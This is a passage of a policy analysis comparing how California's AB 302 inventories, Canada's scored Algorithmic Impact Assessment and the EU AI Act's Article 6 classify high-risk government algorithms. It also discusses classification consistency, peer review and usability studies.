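Some of these systems affect people directly. Prisoners with the highest score on the static risk assessment cannot enter the community re-entry programmes, and they get "High Control" supervision on parole. The prison service cannot change an automated score, so anyone who thinks theirs is wrong must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

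The entries vary in candour. The university disclosed that outside studies had found false positives from AI detectors, especially for students who are not native English speakers. In its COMPAS entry, the prison service used the section on audits of accuracy and bias to describe how staff can override a score, and reported no audit findings there. For research on how well COMPAS works, it cited a RAND Corporation report on prison assessment tools in general. The entry explains what COMPAS is used for, but not whether it is biased.

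Six more agencies had reported seven systems and then withdrawn them:

- two Department of Transportation (Caltrans) tools for analysing traffic and road safety
- a cybersecurity service at the state's stem cell research agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine
- a camera system at the California Science Center, a museum
- the Department of Finance's tool for analysing bills
- a data analysis and modelling system at the Department of Rehabilitation, which serves disabled people
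- a funding portal at the health department that deals with access to care

### Four questions, two systems

The California Department of Technology used four questions to check the systems that agencies reported. COMPAS stayed on the list, while the Department of Finance's tool came off.

**Does the agency have the automated features switched on, and does it use them?** COMPAS is in daily use, while the finance tool was newer. The California Department of Technology's *California will use GenAI to accelerate legislative bill analysis* (2025) announced that Authorium would supply the tool and the finance department would pilot it. Its newness makes little difference, since AB 302 covers systems in development. The question is most useful for a product whose buyer ignores its AI features. The Science Center, for example, confirmed that it had disabled the features on its cameras and had no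 plans to enable them. A change of settings could reverse that answer, and the technology department would probably not hear of it before the next survey.

**Does it materially affect people, in a legal or similarly significant way?** COMPAS does. For example, a high score for substance abuse triggers a referral to a treatment programme, and the scores also help determine how closely agents supervise a parolee. The finance tool summarises bills, collects cost information from the agencies a bill would affect, and finds background data, all for use by a human analyst. A bill can affect millions of people, and a bad cost estimate can help defeat one, so the answer for this tool is no only if AB 302 is about decisions on particular individuals. Caltrans relied on that reading when it wrote that its traffic tool informs research "rather than individualized determinations". The word "individualized"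 is not in the statute, but the phrase "access to, or approval for" supports the reading, which seems right.

**Which areas of life does it affect?** The prison service named education, health care and criminal justice for COMPAS. The finance tool affects none of the listed areas directly. The question helps describe a system but cannot rule one out, because the list is open. The employment department added "unemployment insurance" and the cannabis regulator added its licensees, and the technology department accepted both. But the technology department also noted that the six categories do not include, for example, "tax-related" systems. An information officer at a tax agency could read that as a remark about the list or as permission not to report.

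**Is the output simple and used for an immediate decision, or is it more complex and part of a more comprehensive review?** The finance tool's output is the second kind, because analysts use it as material for a longer document that they have to finish. COMPAS is harder to classify. Its scores are simple, but the prison service trains staff never to rely on a score alone, lets them override it, and compares it with the static risk assessment as a "second opinion". An official who wanted to take COMPAS off the list could truthfully describe it as one part of a comprehensive review. The employment department could say the same of its fraud tool, which it described as one of many factors, with a person reviewing all its output.

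AB 302 does not exempt tools that feed into a wider review, because the law's term "assist" covers them. The technology department evidently did not exempt COMPAS or the fraud tool on that ground, since both stayed on the list. But an information officer who exempted a tool for that reason would be applying something close to the federal "principal basis" test, although AB 302's drafters chose a broader one.

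The finance tool left the list partly on this ground. Its withdrawal statement gives two reasons: the tool materially affects nobody, and no simplified output "assists or replaces human decision-making". The first is convincing, but the second is weaker because an AI-written summary is a simplification and the state bought the tool to assist its analysts.

### A check that mostly removes entries

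The California Department of Technology interviewed the ten agencies that had reported a system. Six of them withdrew everything they had listed, and the total fell from 15 systems in the first submissions to 8 in the final list. The department describes no interviews with the other 165 agencies that replied, none of which had reported a system.

Suppose, for illustration, that California had 20 high-risk systems, and agencies reported 8 of them along with 7 tools that were not high-risk. If interviews removed those 7 tools, every remaining entry would be correct, but the list would still include only 8 of the 20 high-risk systems, or 40 percent. If the interviewers also talked one agency out of a correct entry, the figure would fall to 35 percent. Interviews like these reduce over-classification but leave most under-classification uncorrected.

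Most of the real withdrawals look right. AB 302 excludes firewalls and antivirus software, so a service that monitors for cyberattacks is easy to exclude too. Traffic research does not decide anything about a particular driver. Two withdrawals are harder to judge. The Department of Rehabilitation said that its "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" system used only compilations of data, which the law excludes, although the name suggests that it did more than that. The health agency said that its funding portal did not use AI, statistical modelling or data analytics to determine eligibility. If the portal applies fixed rules instead, AB 302 does not cover it, however much its decisions matter to applicants. In the other five cases, the agency mentioned consulting the technology department before withdrawing. These two agencies did not mention doing so, though the department agreed with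 their withdrawals as well.

The technology department had a stake in the finance tool it reviewed, because it also supports and maintains the tool. The two Caltrans systems appear to be projects the state announced in 2025 as showpieces for generative AI. The withdrawals still look correct, but a department that promotes some of the tools it checks has a reason to accept too easily that they are harmless.

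Copeland and Glaberson think two systems are missing from the inventory. One is a model that sorts people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes, by predicted risk and by how far they underuse services. It classifies people and concerns health care, so it seems a strong candidate for inclusion if staff use it to decide who gets which services. The other is an assessment system that, they write, has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. Its effects are more serious, but if it works by fixed rules, the health agency's argument about its funding portal would also apply. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* lists other missing systems, including Poppy, an assistant that state employees can use to draft documents and research policy. Whether Poppy belongs in the inventory depends on how each employee uses it, which a survey of information officers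 is unlikely to capture.

KPBS also reported that the technology department credited its longer list to closer questioning of agencies. In the published inventory, the department describes more thorough questioning but does not credit it with finding any systems. Interviews took place only after an agency had reported a system, so they cannot explain why an agency that said no in 2024 said yes the next time. At most, an interview about one system may have brought up another at the same agency. Agencies could also add systems through a supplemental survey after the deadline, but the department did not publish how many entries arrived that way or what prompted them. The new entries therefore came from the agencies themselves, and their reasons for changing their answers are not on record.

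Checking for missing systems need not be expensive. State regulations require prison staff to use COMPAS and the static risk assessment, and the fraud tool appears in a report that the Legislature demanded, so someone searching public documents could have found all three in 2024. The department could also interview a random sample of the agencies that reported no high-risk systems. If 2 out of 20 had one, that would suggest about 16 among the 165, although a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error.

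### Why the answers changed

Both inventories quote the same definition of high risk, so the definition can't explain the change. The 2024 version of the California Government Code's *Section 11546.45.5* added a definition of artificial intelligence, but that doesn't explain why COMPAS was newly reported, because COMPAS is an actuarial tool and AB 302 already covered statistical modelling. COMPAS and the fraud tool, which were known to be in use in both periods, went from unreported to high-risk. Federal agencies, by contrast, mostly kept their labels from one year to the next.

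Some officials may not have read the definition at all in 2024, so the change between the two years does not show that they interpreted it differently. An information officer could have answered "no" for every system after weighing "simplified output" carefully and reaching a strange conclusion, or after spending a minute on an email. If officials skipped the definition, better wording would not have helped. Neither would the four questions, since nobody asked them of agencies that reported nothing.

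A change in who answered may have mattered more. In 2024 the technology department surveyed 24 California State University offices and campuses separately, and none of the 22 that replied reported a high-risk system. In the second survey the university gave one answer for all of them and reported three. This change also accounts for most of the fall from 204 agencies to 182. A campus may have regarded Proctorio as ordinary classroom software, while a central office asked about the whole university had more reason to check. But at least one of the three systems was new, because the job application tool dates from 2025, and the inventory does not show when each campus began using these products.

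The prison service's COMPAS entry offers a useful model. Different interviewers could score the same prisoner differently, so the service tests whether they agree. Nobody has tested the information officers this way, by sending several of them the same description of a system and comparing their answers. The inventories alone don't show how far any two officials would agree, so nobody can calculate a kappa for California.

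Incentives probably explain part of why agencies reported no high-risk systems, though they might work differently at a federal agency. AB 302 does not require testing, an impact assessment or an appeal process, so reporting a system meant little extra work for a Californian official beyond filling in a form. Saying no was still easier. Copeland and Glaberson point out that nobody verifies the answers and that an agency faces no consequences for a wrong one, whereas honestly listing a system invites questions from reporters and, for a fraud tool, possibly attention from fraudsters.

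Publicity may have changed that calculation. Both systems that CalMatters had asked about in 2025 appeared on the next list. The two that Copeland and Glaberson named did not, but their commentary came out after the list did. Press attention cannot fully explain the new entries, because the university and the cannabis regulator also reported systems, and the prison service reported two tools besides COMPAS.

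Copeland and Glaberson argue that the law was bound to fail, because disclosure leaves agencies free to adopt these systems and builds a bureaucracy that makes them seem normal. The second inventory is some evidence against this. In 2025 the employment department would not confirm that its fraud tool was running, but a year later it had published what the tool does, what data it uses and how to contest a refusal. However, the entry covers only unemployment insurance. According to the department, staff in its disability insurance programme also reviewed 1,828 claimants and 3,321 medical providers that the tool had flagged in the first nine months of 2024. The department may have stopped using the tool there, or it may have answered only for the programme that reporters had asked about.

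The reporting duty under AB 302 ends in January 2029. The bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would have extended it to 2032, but the version that became law in June 2026 was about remote access to internet-connected cars, according to CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026).

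## Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government asks its departments 106 questions and adds up the points, a method it has used since 2019. California gives each agency a definition of high risk and accepts a yes or no answer. If Matland's model is right, Canada's method should produce more uniform results.

Departments fill in the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive was issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government operations. It took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020. A department completes the assessment when it starts designing a system and again before launch, then publishes the final version. The programme's assistant deputy minister, a senior manager, is responsible for the result. Departments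 therefore still classify their own systems, but a formula converts their answers into a tier.

### From answers to a level

The formula appears in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page updated in May 2026. Departments collect risk points on 65 questions and mitigation points on 41 others. The sample questions below paraphrase the secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which lists the questions but not how many points each answer is worth.

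| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Is the project in an area of intense public scrutiny? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a non-automated fallback? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Is the algorithm a trade secret? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern, for example, health or immigration? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Are the effects reversible? |
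| Data | 16 | 55 | Will the system use personal information? |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Will you consult the clients most affected? |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Will you log the occasions when staff override the system? |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** | |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
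2. Add up the mitigation points. If they reach 80 percent of the maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15 percent from the raw score. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
3. Divide the result by 169. The percentage determines the level.

The table lists the main safeguards for each level in the 2023 version of the secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The point ranges assume ordinary rounding.

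| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little to none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Points | 0–43 | 44–85 | 86–127 | 128–169 |
| Notice that software is involved | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
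| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing, monitoring and telling people how to challenge a decision. The Treasury Board has since revised the directive. The secretariat's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed requiring public notice and basic training even at Level I, and an assistant deputy minister's approval at Levels I and II. Existing systems had until June 24, 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting an American AI risk standard to Canadian rules.

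### What the weights do

The data questions are worth slightly more than the impact questions. A system with the maximum score for impact and for the type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 percent. That is Level II, even if its decisions have the irreversible and perpetual effects that the 2023 directive says Level IV decisions often have. Departments must apply the safeguards that match the score, not the description. In practice, a system that could do such harm would probably also use personal data and attract scrutiny, which would add points. But it would need 26 more points to reach Level III, and no single answer can raise it to that level.

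The same arithmetic makes the result depend less on who fills in the form. Many questions are factual, such as the highest security classification of the data, and two officials should answer them alike. A disagreement on the average risk question changes the score by at most 2.6 points, whereas a disagreement about "a principal basis" decides the whole tier. If scores fell evenly between 0 and 169, two teams five points apart would land in different levels only about 9 percent of the time, and teams 15 points apart about 27 percent of the time. A 15-point gap is plausible if one team consistently takes the milder view, since eight of the impact questions ask for a judgment on a four-step scale.

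### Two readings of a face-matching tool

In August 2025 Canada's immigration department published an assessment of facial recognition in the Passport Program. According to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, the software helps authenticate identities and detect fraud. In a hypothetical case, another department plans a similar tool for travel permits. The software compares each applicant's photograph with those on file and flags possible fraud to an officer, who may delay or refuse the permit.

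Two teams in that department score the tool. They agree on questions worth 75 points and differ by one step on five others. The example uses real questions with invented scores, and assumes that the four steps on each scale are worth one to four points.

| Question | Lenient team | Cautious team |
|---|---|---|
| Can the effects be reversed? | Likely (2): a refused applicant can reapply | With difficulty (3): nobody can give back a missed funeral |
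| How long could they last? | Briefly (1): officers clear most flags within days | Months (2): a fraud flag could affect later applications |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Moderate (2): an officer checks every flag | High (3): errors may fall more heavily on some groups |
| Effect on economic interests | Little (1): most applicants are tourists | Moderate (2): some travel for work |
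| Effect of wrongly flagging or missing someone | Moderate (2): the officer can ask for more documents | High (3): an innocent person may face an investigation |
| Other risk questions | 75 | 75 |
| **Raw score** | **83 (49%)** | **88 (52%)** |
| **Level** | **II** | **III** |

A reasonable person could defend either column. Under the 2023 requirements, the cautious team must get the department head's approval, provide training courses for staff, and have a person make each final decision. None of these requirements applies to the lenient team.

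Now suppose both teams have 61 mitigation points, one short of the deduction. The cautious team agrees to publish its process for testing data for bias, which earns one more point. Its tool's score falls to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, or 44 percent, and the tool drops to Level II. The deduction would lower any tool with a raw score from 86 to 100 by one level.

Rewarding mitigation is defensible, since a department with 62 points has promised or adopted many protections. But a sliding deduction would reward the same effort without letting one minor answer affect the score so much.

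### Deciding whether the directive applies

Before anyone scores a system, someone must decide whether the directive covers it. The secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five tests. The system must be in use by a federal department. The department must have developed, bought or significantly modified it after April 1, 2020. The system must be part of an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must assist or replace human judgment. It must also be in production, which includes pilots that affect real clients.

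Like California's law, the directive covers tools that merely assist a decision, even if an officer has the final say. The guide's examples include a summary of client information that officers use to determine eligibility. A Canadian manager could not exempt the invented benefits tool by arguing that it only saves reading time.

Other tools are harder to classify. The directive doesn't cover clerical work, such as checking that a form's mandatory fields are complete, but it does cover presenting an officer with information from several sources. The American refugee office's tool, which extracts facts and flags missing ones, does some of both. The directive also excludes systems that apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, so someone has to decide whether a rule is clear enough to apply without judgment.

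Some gaps come from exemptions rather than interpretation. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute. National security systems are also exempt, although the secretariat urges departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can.

An earlier version of the directive applied to systems used to "recommend or make" a decision. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, the secretariat officials Bitar, Hall and Deshaies explain that the word "recommend" led officials to think systems with a smaller role were exempt. The drafters had meant to include anything that could influence a decision, even software that only recognises text in a client's documents. The 2023 version covers any system used to make a decision "or a related assessment about a client". The secretariat changed its wording after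 learning how people read it, whereas OMB left "principal basis" undefined.

### Answers that need judgment

The form also leaves departments discretion when they do not know an answer. The secretariat tells them to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. A department that knows little about a vendor's product may therefore get a lower score than one that has investigated it. The form partly guards against this for training data, where officials can answer "unsure" but must explain why.

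Departments can also earn mitigation points for plans in the design phase, when most of these questions begin "Will you". Before launch, the wording changes to "Have you" or "Do you", so the final score should count a planned measure only if the department has carried it out. But many of the later questions ask only whether a process exists, so a department with a thin two-page procedure for testing data can truthfully answer yes.

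Departments get credit on some questions for things they have to do anyway. At every impact level, they must give clients a way to challenge a decision, and the mitigation questions cover this. At Level II and above, they must also analyse how the system affects different groups, and the mitigation questions include a similar analysis of the data. The secretariat notes that adopting the safeguards for a level does not change the level, but the same safeguards can count towards the deduction when the department completes a new assessment.

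Departments also decide when to reassess. They must do so on a schedule they set themselves and whenever a system's functions or scope change. According to the scope guide, a new group of clients or better analytical capabilities count as significant changes, while security patches and routine retraining do not. A vendor that replaces the language model inside a product could plausibly describe the change as either an upgrade or maintenance.

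### How many assessments are missing

Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. By the third review, there were five. Bitar and colleagues pointed out that the directive covered only newer systems and that the pandemic had diverted staff, but they also thought many institutions might not know about the directive. In the 2019–20 fiscal year, another federal agency had counted more than 300 AI projects at various stages. Departments had published some assessments only after the systems were in use, and the secretariat had taken no disciplinary action. The 2023 version of the directive explicitly required publication before launch.

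The World Privacy Forum, a research group, reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) that the total had reached 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them for the immigration department's systems. That department processes a great many applications, so it may have more systems to assess. It may also be more diligent than other departments. Deshaies and Hall, who help run the process, told the group that assessments improved when legal and subject specialists joined the technical staff. Information technology departments had handled many of the early assessments, and Deshaies doubted that people without a background in human rights or law were equipped to do them.

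In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, which offers another way to look for gaps. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), by Das, Tessono and colleagues, analyses all 409 entries, from 42 institutions. Dividing 22 by 409 would be misleading, because the register includes early projects and many tools that make no decisions about people. Das and colleagues found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use, but internal use does not exempt a system from the directive. For example, the scope guide covers summaries that only officers see.

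The register is of limited help because its fields, as listed by Das and colleagues, include each system's users, developer and data sources but not its impact level. They also found that the entries obscure how staff use their discretion with the systems. According to the OECD, the register is an early version that the government assembled from existing sources such as published assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Someone could still look for an assessment matching each entry that describes a tool for handling applications, but no such comparison appears to exist for 2025 or 2026, and neither does a count of published assessments at each level.

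### Has anyone scored the same system twice?

No published study appears to have asked two officials to score the same system with the Canadian questionnaire and compared the results. The closest is a classroom exercise in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023). Johnson and Heidari randomly assigned 38 American university students to teams of three or four, and each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Each team had part of an 80-minute class to complete an impact assessment from Canada, the US government or Microsoft for an imaginary video chatbot, meant either for general use or for screening job candidates.

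More than one team may well have used the Canadian form on the same product, since there were two products and three forms. But Johnson and Heidari studied how the exercise affected the students' thinking, and their main findings do not compare scores. Half the students changed their rating of how concerned they were about generative AI, and 15 of those 19 became more concerned. After the exercise, several raised problems that nobody had listed before it, such as job losses. A questionnaire may therefore be worth filling in even if its score is unreliable.

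Many of the students who used the Canadian form did not understand how the score worked or what it meant, and one wanted to go back and "see what alternative choices would result in a lower score". A department can do this because the form displays a running score. In the version the students used, the answers stayed on the user's computer, where the government could not see them, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. Trying different answers is useful when it shows a team which design change would make the system safer. But a team can also use it to find which description of the same design scores lowest, and nobody outside would see the earlier attempts.

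The students had only a one-paragraph description of a hypothetical product, so a real programme team would have less to guess. The team would also have a launch date and a reason to prefer Level II.

### Publication and peer review

Canadian departments publish their answers, and many questions ask for reasons, so outsiders have much more to examine than they do in HHS's two-sentence justifications. In the permit example, a reader could see that the lenient team considered a refusal reversible because applicants can reapply, and could object to that reasoning. The portal also offers assessments as data files that the questionnaire can reload, so a researcher should be able to load a department's answers, edit one and see whether the level changes.

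However, readers see only the final version, and a system that a department wrongly considers out of scope never appears on the portal.

Peer review should catch some errors before launch. The secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) requires an expert in a relevant field to first check the department's answers against the documents and confirm the impact level. If the answers need correcting, the review stops until the department deals with the problem. The final report must state whether the level is right. A review can move a system to a higher level, unlike California's interviews, which mostly removed entries.

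The review requirement starts at Level II, so a system that a department wrongly scores at Level I gets no reviewer, even though that error would remove the most safeguards. Short reviews of a random sample of Level I systems would help, and so would sampling systems that departments consider out of scope.

The reviewer's limited independence is another weakness. The department chooses the reviewer, supplies the documents and may pay for the work. The secretariat lists payment and institutional ties as possible conflicts of interest, recommends experts from outside the department, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. A review also takes about one to three months and comes late in the project, when a finding that raises the level could delay the launch. The assistant deputy minister considers the report before launch, and the department may reject a recommendation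 if it explains why.

At the time of the third review, departments did not have to publish anything about their peer reviews, so it was impossible to judge whether the peer reviews worked. Now departments must publish the full review or a plain-language summary. The passport programme's portal entry lists peer review among its keywords, so at least some of this material is probably public. Nobody seems to have counted how often a reviewer has changed a level, though.

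Even a careful and independent reviewer might not reduce the variation between teams. The guide asks reviewers to validate the department's answers, and a reviewer of the permit tool could validate either team's, since both gave sensible reasons. Reviewers could instead answer the eight four-step questions before seeing the department's answers, then publish both sets. This would add perhaps an hour, since they have to read the documents anyway. After a few dozen systems, anyone could calculate a kappa for each question and see which ones need clearer wording. The comparison would also show whether departments rate their own systems lower than outsiders do.

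## The EU AI Act: what happens when non-lawyers classify a system

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems through a chain of mostly yes-or-no questions, and a single answer can decide the tier. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, one mild answer moves a score by a few points at most. The Act came into force in August 2024 and covers companies as well as public bodies, so researchers have been able to watch company staff apply it. Their studies are close to direct evidence of how people without legal training apply tier criteria.

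The Act also moves classification to the "provider", the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An agency that buys software is usually only a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system, so vendors will set the tier of much of the software that European public bodies use. But an agency becomes the provider if it builds a system itself, or if it gives a purchased tool a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A manager who uses a general-purpose summariser on benefit claims may take on the vendor's duties without noticing. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that answer questions about the Act, includes a similar question about a contractor. It rates the question "hard", and a full answer draws on five articles and an annex.

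### Article 6 as a sequence of questions

The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements, such as risk management, data quality checks, logging, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only have to meet transparency rules. Everything else falls into what *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls a residual category, where the stricter rules are voluntary.

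Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. Once a provider has established that the Act covers its system and does not ban it, the questions run as follows:

1. **Is it part of a regulated product?** The system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or is such a product itself, and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.
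2. **Is its use on the Annex III list?** The list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system that gets a "no" to both this question and the first is not high-risk.
3. **Does it profile people?** A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.
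4. **Does an exception in Article 6(3) apply?** If so, the provider can treat the listed system as not high-risk, but must document its reasoning and register the system. Otherwise the system is high-risk.

The exceptions cover listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions, and the Act's preamble gives examples of each.

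| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| It improves the result of work a person has already finished | Polishing the tone of a finished draft |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment | Checking whether a teacher's marks departed from the teacher's usual pattern |
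| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files |

Legislators did most of the risk assessment when they wrote the Annex III list, so the person classifying a system mainly has to say what it is for. The fourth question also requires that person to assess some of the risk.

### The benefits tool again

The hypothetical benefits tool is not part of a regulated product, but Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. The first manager, who thinks the tool only saves reading time, could call the summary a preparatory task. The preamble supports this reading, since its examples of preparatory work include software that processes the text in files. The second manager could reply that the summary materially influences the outcome if caseworkers read it instead of the file. They would disagree about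 the American "principal basis" test for the same reason, although the EU's "materially influencing" test should cover more systems.

The profiling question is easier to answer. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health or economic situation. A summary that only repeats what the doctors wrote is probably not profiling. If the designer adds a line estimating whether the claimant can work, the tool profiles people and is high-risk, even if caseworkers read the file carefully. Similarly, COMPAS, which scores prisoners in California, could not be exempted from the EU's high-risk list on the ground that its scores are one part of a wider review.

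This rule works because it depends on what the software does, not on how busy staff use it. But it over-classifies some systems. A feature that guesses which claimants would rather get letters than emails evaluates personal preferences, so it could push a harmless benefits tool into the upper tier.

Disagreement can also accumulate over a chain of questions. If two officials agreed on each of the four questions 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all four only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). They can sometimes reach the same tier with different answers, so they would agree on the tier at least 66 percent of the time.

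### When the rules start

Nobody has to follow Article 6 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. The high-risk rules, including the classification rules, now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026.

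Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on Article 6 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). On May 19 it released a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which explains how it interprets the main terms and gives practical examples. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026), the Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and promised a final version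 by the end of 2026.

The guidelines may matter more than their legal status suggests. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from them, so a provider who departs from them will need well-reasoned documentation. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), an article by the law firm Freshfields, calls them the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to apply the rules. American managers are in much the same position with OPM's hiring memo.

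### Seventy-eight people and a web tool

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how practitioners classify their own systems. The three work at the Technical University of Munich and Siemens. They turned the Act into a web tool with up to 11 questions, which two legal experts checked. Users could open definitions, examples of classified systems, links to the legal text and an expert's contact details. All the participants worked for one international company with more than 100,000 employees.

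In the first phase, 11 employees each classified an AI system from their own work while at least two researchers watched by video call. The systems included an assistant for drafting service descriptions, software that adjusts heating and ventilation, and a program that scans live video from trains for fights. The researchers wrote down where people got stuck and turned the patterns into statements. They then asked the participants whether they agreed with the statements, and ten replied.

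Users had trouble with several terms. Some could not tell whether their software met the Act's definition of an AI system. Others struggled with "safety component", partly because other EU laws define it differently, so an engineer who knew the machinery rules could apply the wrong definition without realising it. The question about outside assessment was harder, because users had to know whether any of 20 product laws covered their system and what each law required. People with a clearly defined system were more confident than people whose product had many functions or was still changing.

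Some mistakes came from the wording of the questions. When asked whether their system was intended for a banned practice, several participants thought about how someone might misuse it, and often answered incorrectly as a result. Participants who were unsure sometimes picked an answer and carried on.

Afterwards, half of those who gave an opinion said they felt confident using the tool without help. Only a quarter said the wording made the questions difficult, but the researchers had sometimes explained questions when asked, which probably lowered that figure.

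In the second phase, 67 employees used the tool alone after a short tutorial, while the software logged what they opened. Twenty-one of them, or 31 percent, reported difficulty with at least one question, and nine of those named the question about product laws and outside assessment. Users opened definitions and examples most often, and links to the legal text were the least useful form of help. Only six people clicked on the expert's contact details, yet having an expert available got the highest rating in the survey. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that people who need an expert value one highly, while the rest are indifferent.

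The study records where people hesitate, but not how often they are wrong. In the second phase, nobody checked the 67 classifications against a lawyer's. An employee who misread "safety component" but felt sure would be counted among the 46 who reported no difficulty. Each participant also classified a different system, so the results do not show whether two people would have agreed. The paper's conclusion that the support features produced more consistent classifications therefore goes beyond its evidence.

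Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that the setup resembles small firms and public institutions, because participants worked without their company's legal department. The comparison is reasonable, but the participants were probably better prepared than staff in public offices. Most of the 11 observed employees had backgrounds in data science, computing or mathematics, and none said they were unfamiliar with the Act. A benefits manager would know less about the software, but would seldom face the question that caused participants the most trouble, because office software is rarely part of a regulated product. The manager would find it harder to decide whether an Article 6(3) exception applies. The tool included that question, but Schnitzer and colleagues say little about it, perhaps because few industrial systems are on the Annex III list.

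### A new definition of "safety component"

The 2026 amendments clarify one of the terms that troubled participants. The original Act defined a safety component as something that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure endangers people or property, but it didn't explain what a safety function was. The European Parliament and Council conceded that this was not clear enough for providers. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

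Under the amendment, the heating and ventilation software is fairly clearly not a safety component in an ordinary office building, where its purpose is comfort. In a laboratory that relies on ventilation to remove fumes, the same software probably is one, because a failure could hurt someone. The provider may have sold it for both uses. The amendment has shifted the argument from the meaning of a phrase to the consequences of a failure, which an engineer is better able to assess.

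The amendments make the question about outside assessment only slightly easier. They exclude products that need an assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, and move machinery into a group of products that sector laws will regulate directly. But someone still has to apply Article 6 to find out whether the AI in a machine is high-risk, so the problem remains for the engineer with two definitions in mind.

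### Were the answers right?

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, used a draft of the Act to sort 106 company systems into risk tiers. It judged 18 percent high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, but could not classify the other 40 percent, even though the people doing the sorting knew the subject well. Some of the uncertainty came from wording that legislators later changed, and the exceptions in Article 6(3) were not yet final.

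Hanif and colleagues did measure accuracy. They built a decision tree from a draft of the Act and tested whether people without legal training could use it to classify systems correctly. They found early evidence that self-service classification is feasible. Schnitzer and colleagues describe this work as the closest to their own, but the employees in their later study often had trouble deciding what their system was for, whereas a test case has a fixed description and a right answer.

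*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same Siemens researchers, did measure agreement, but on a different task. Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 requirements that the Act imposes on high-risk systems by whether each mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, a management process or documentation. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for the groups in the British police workshop.

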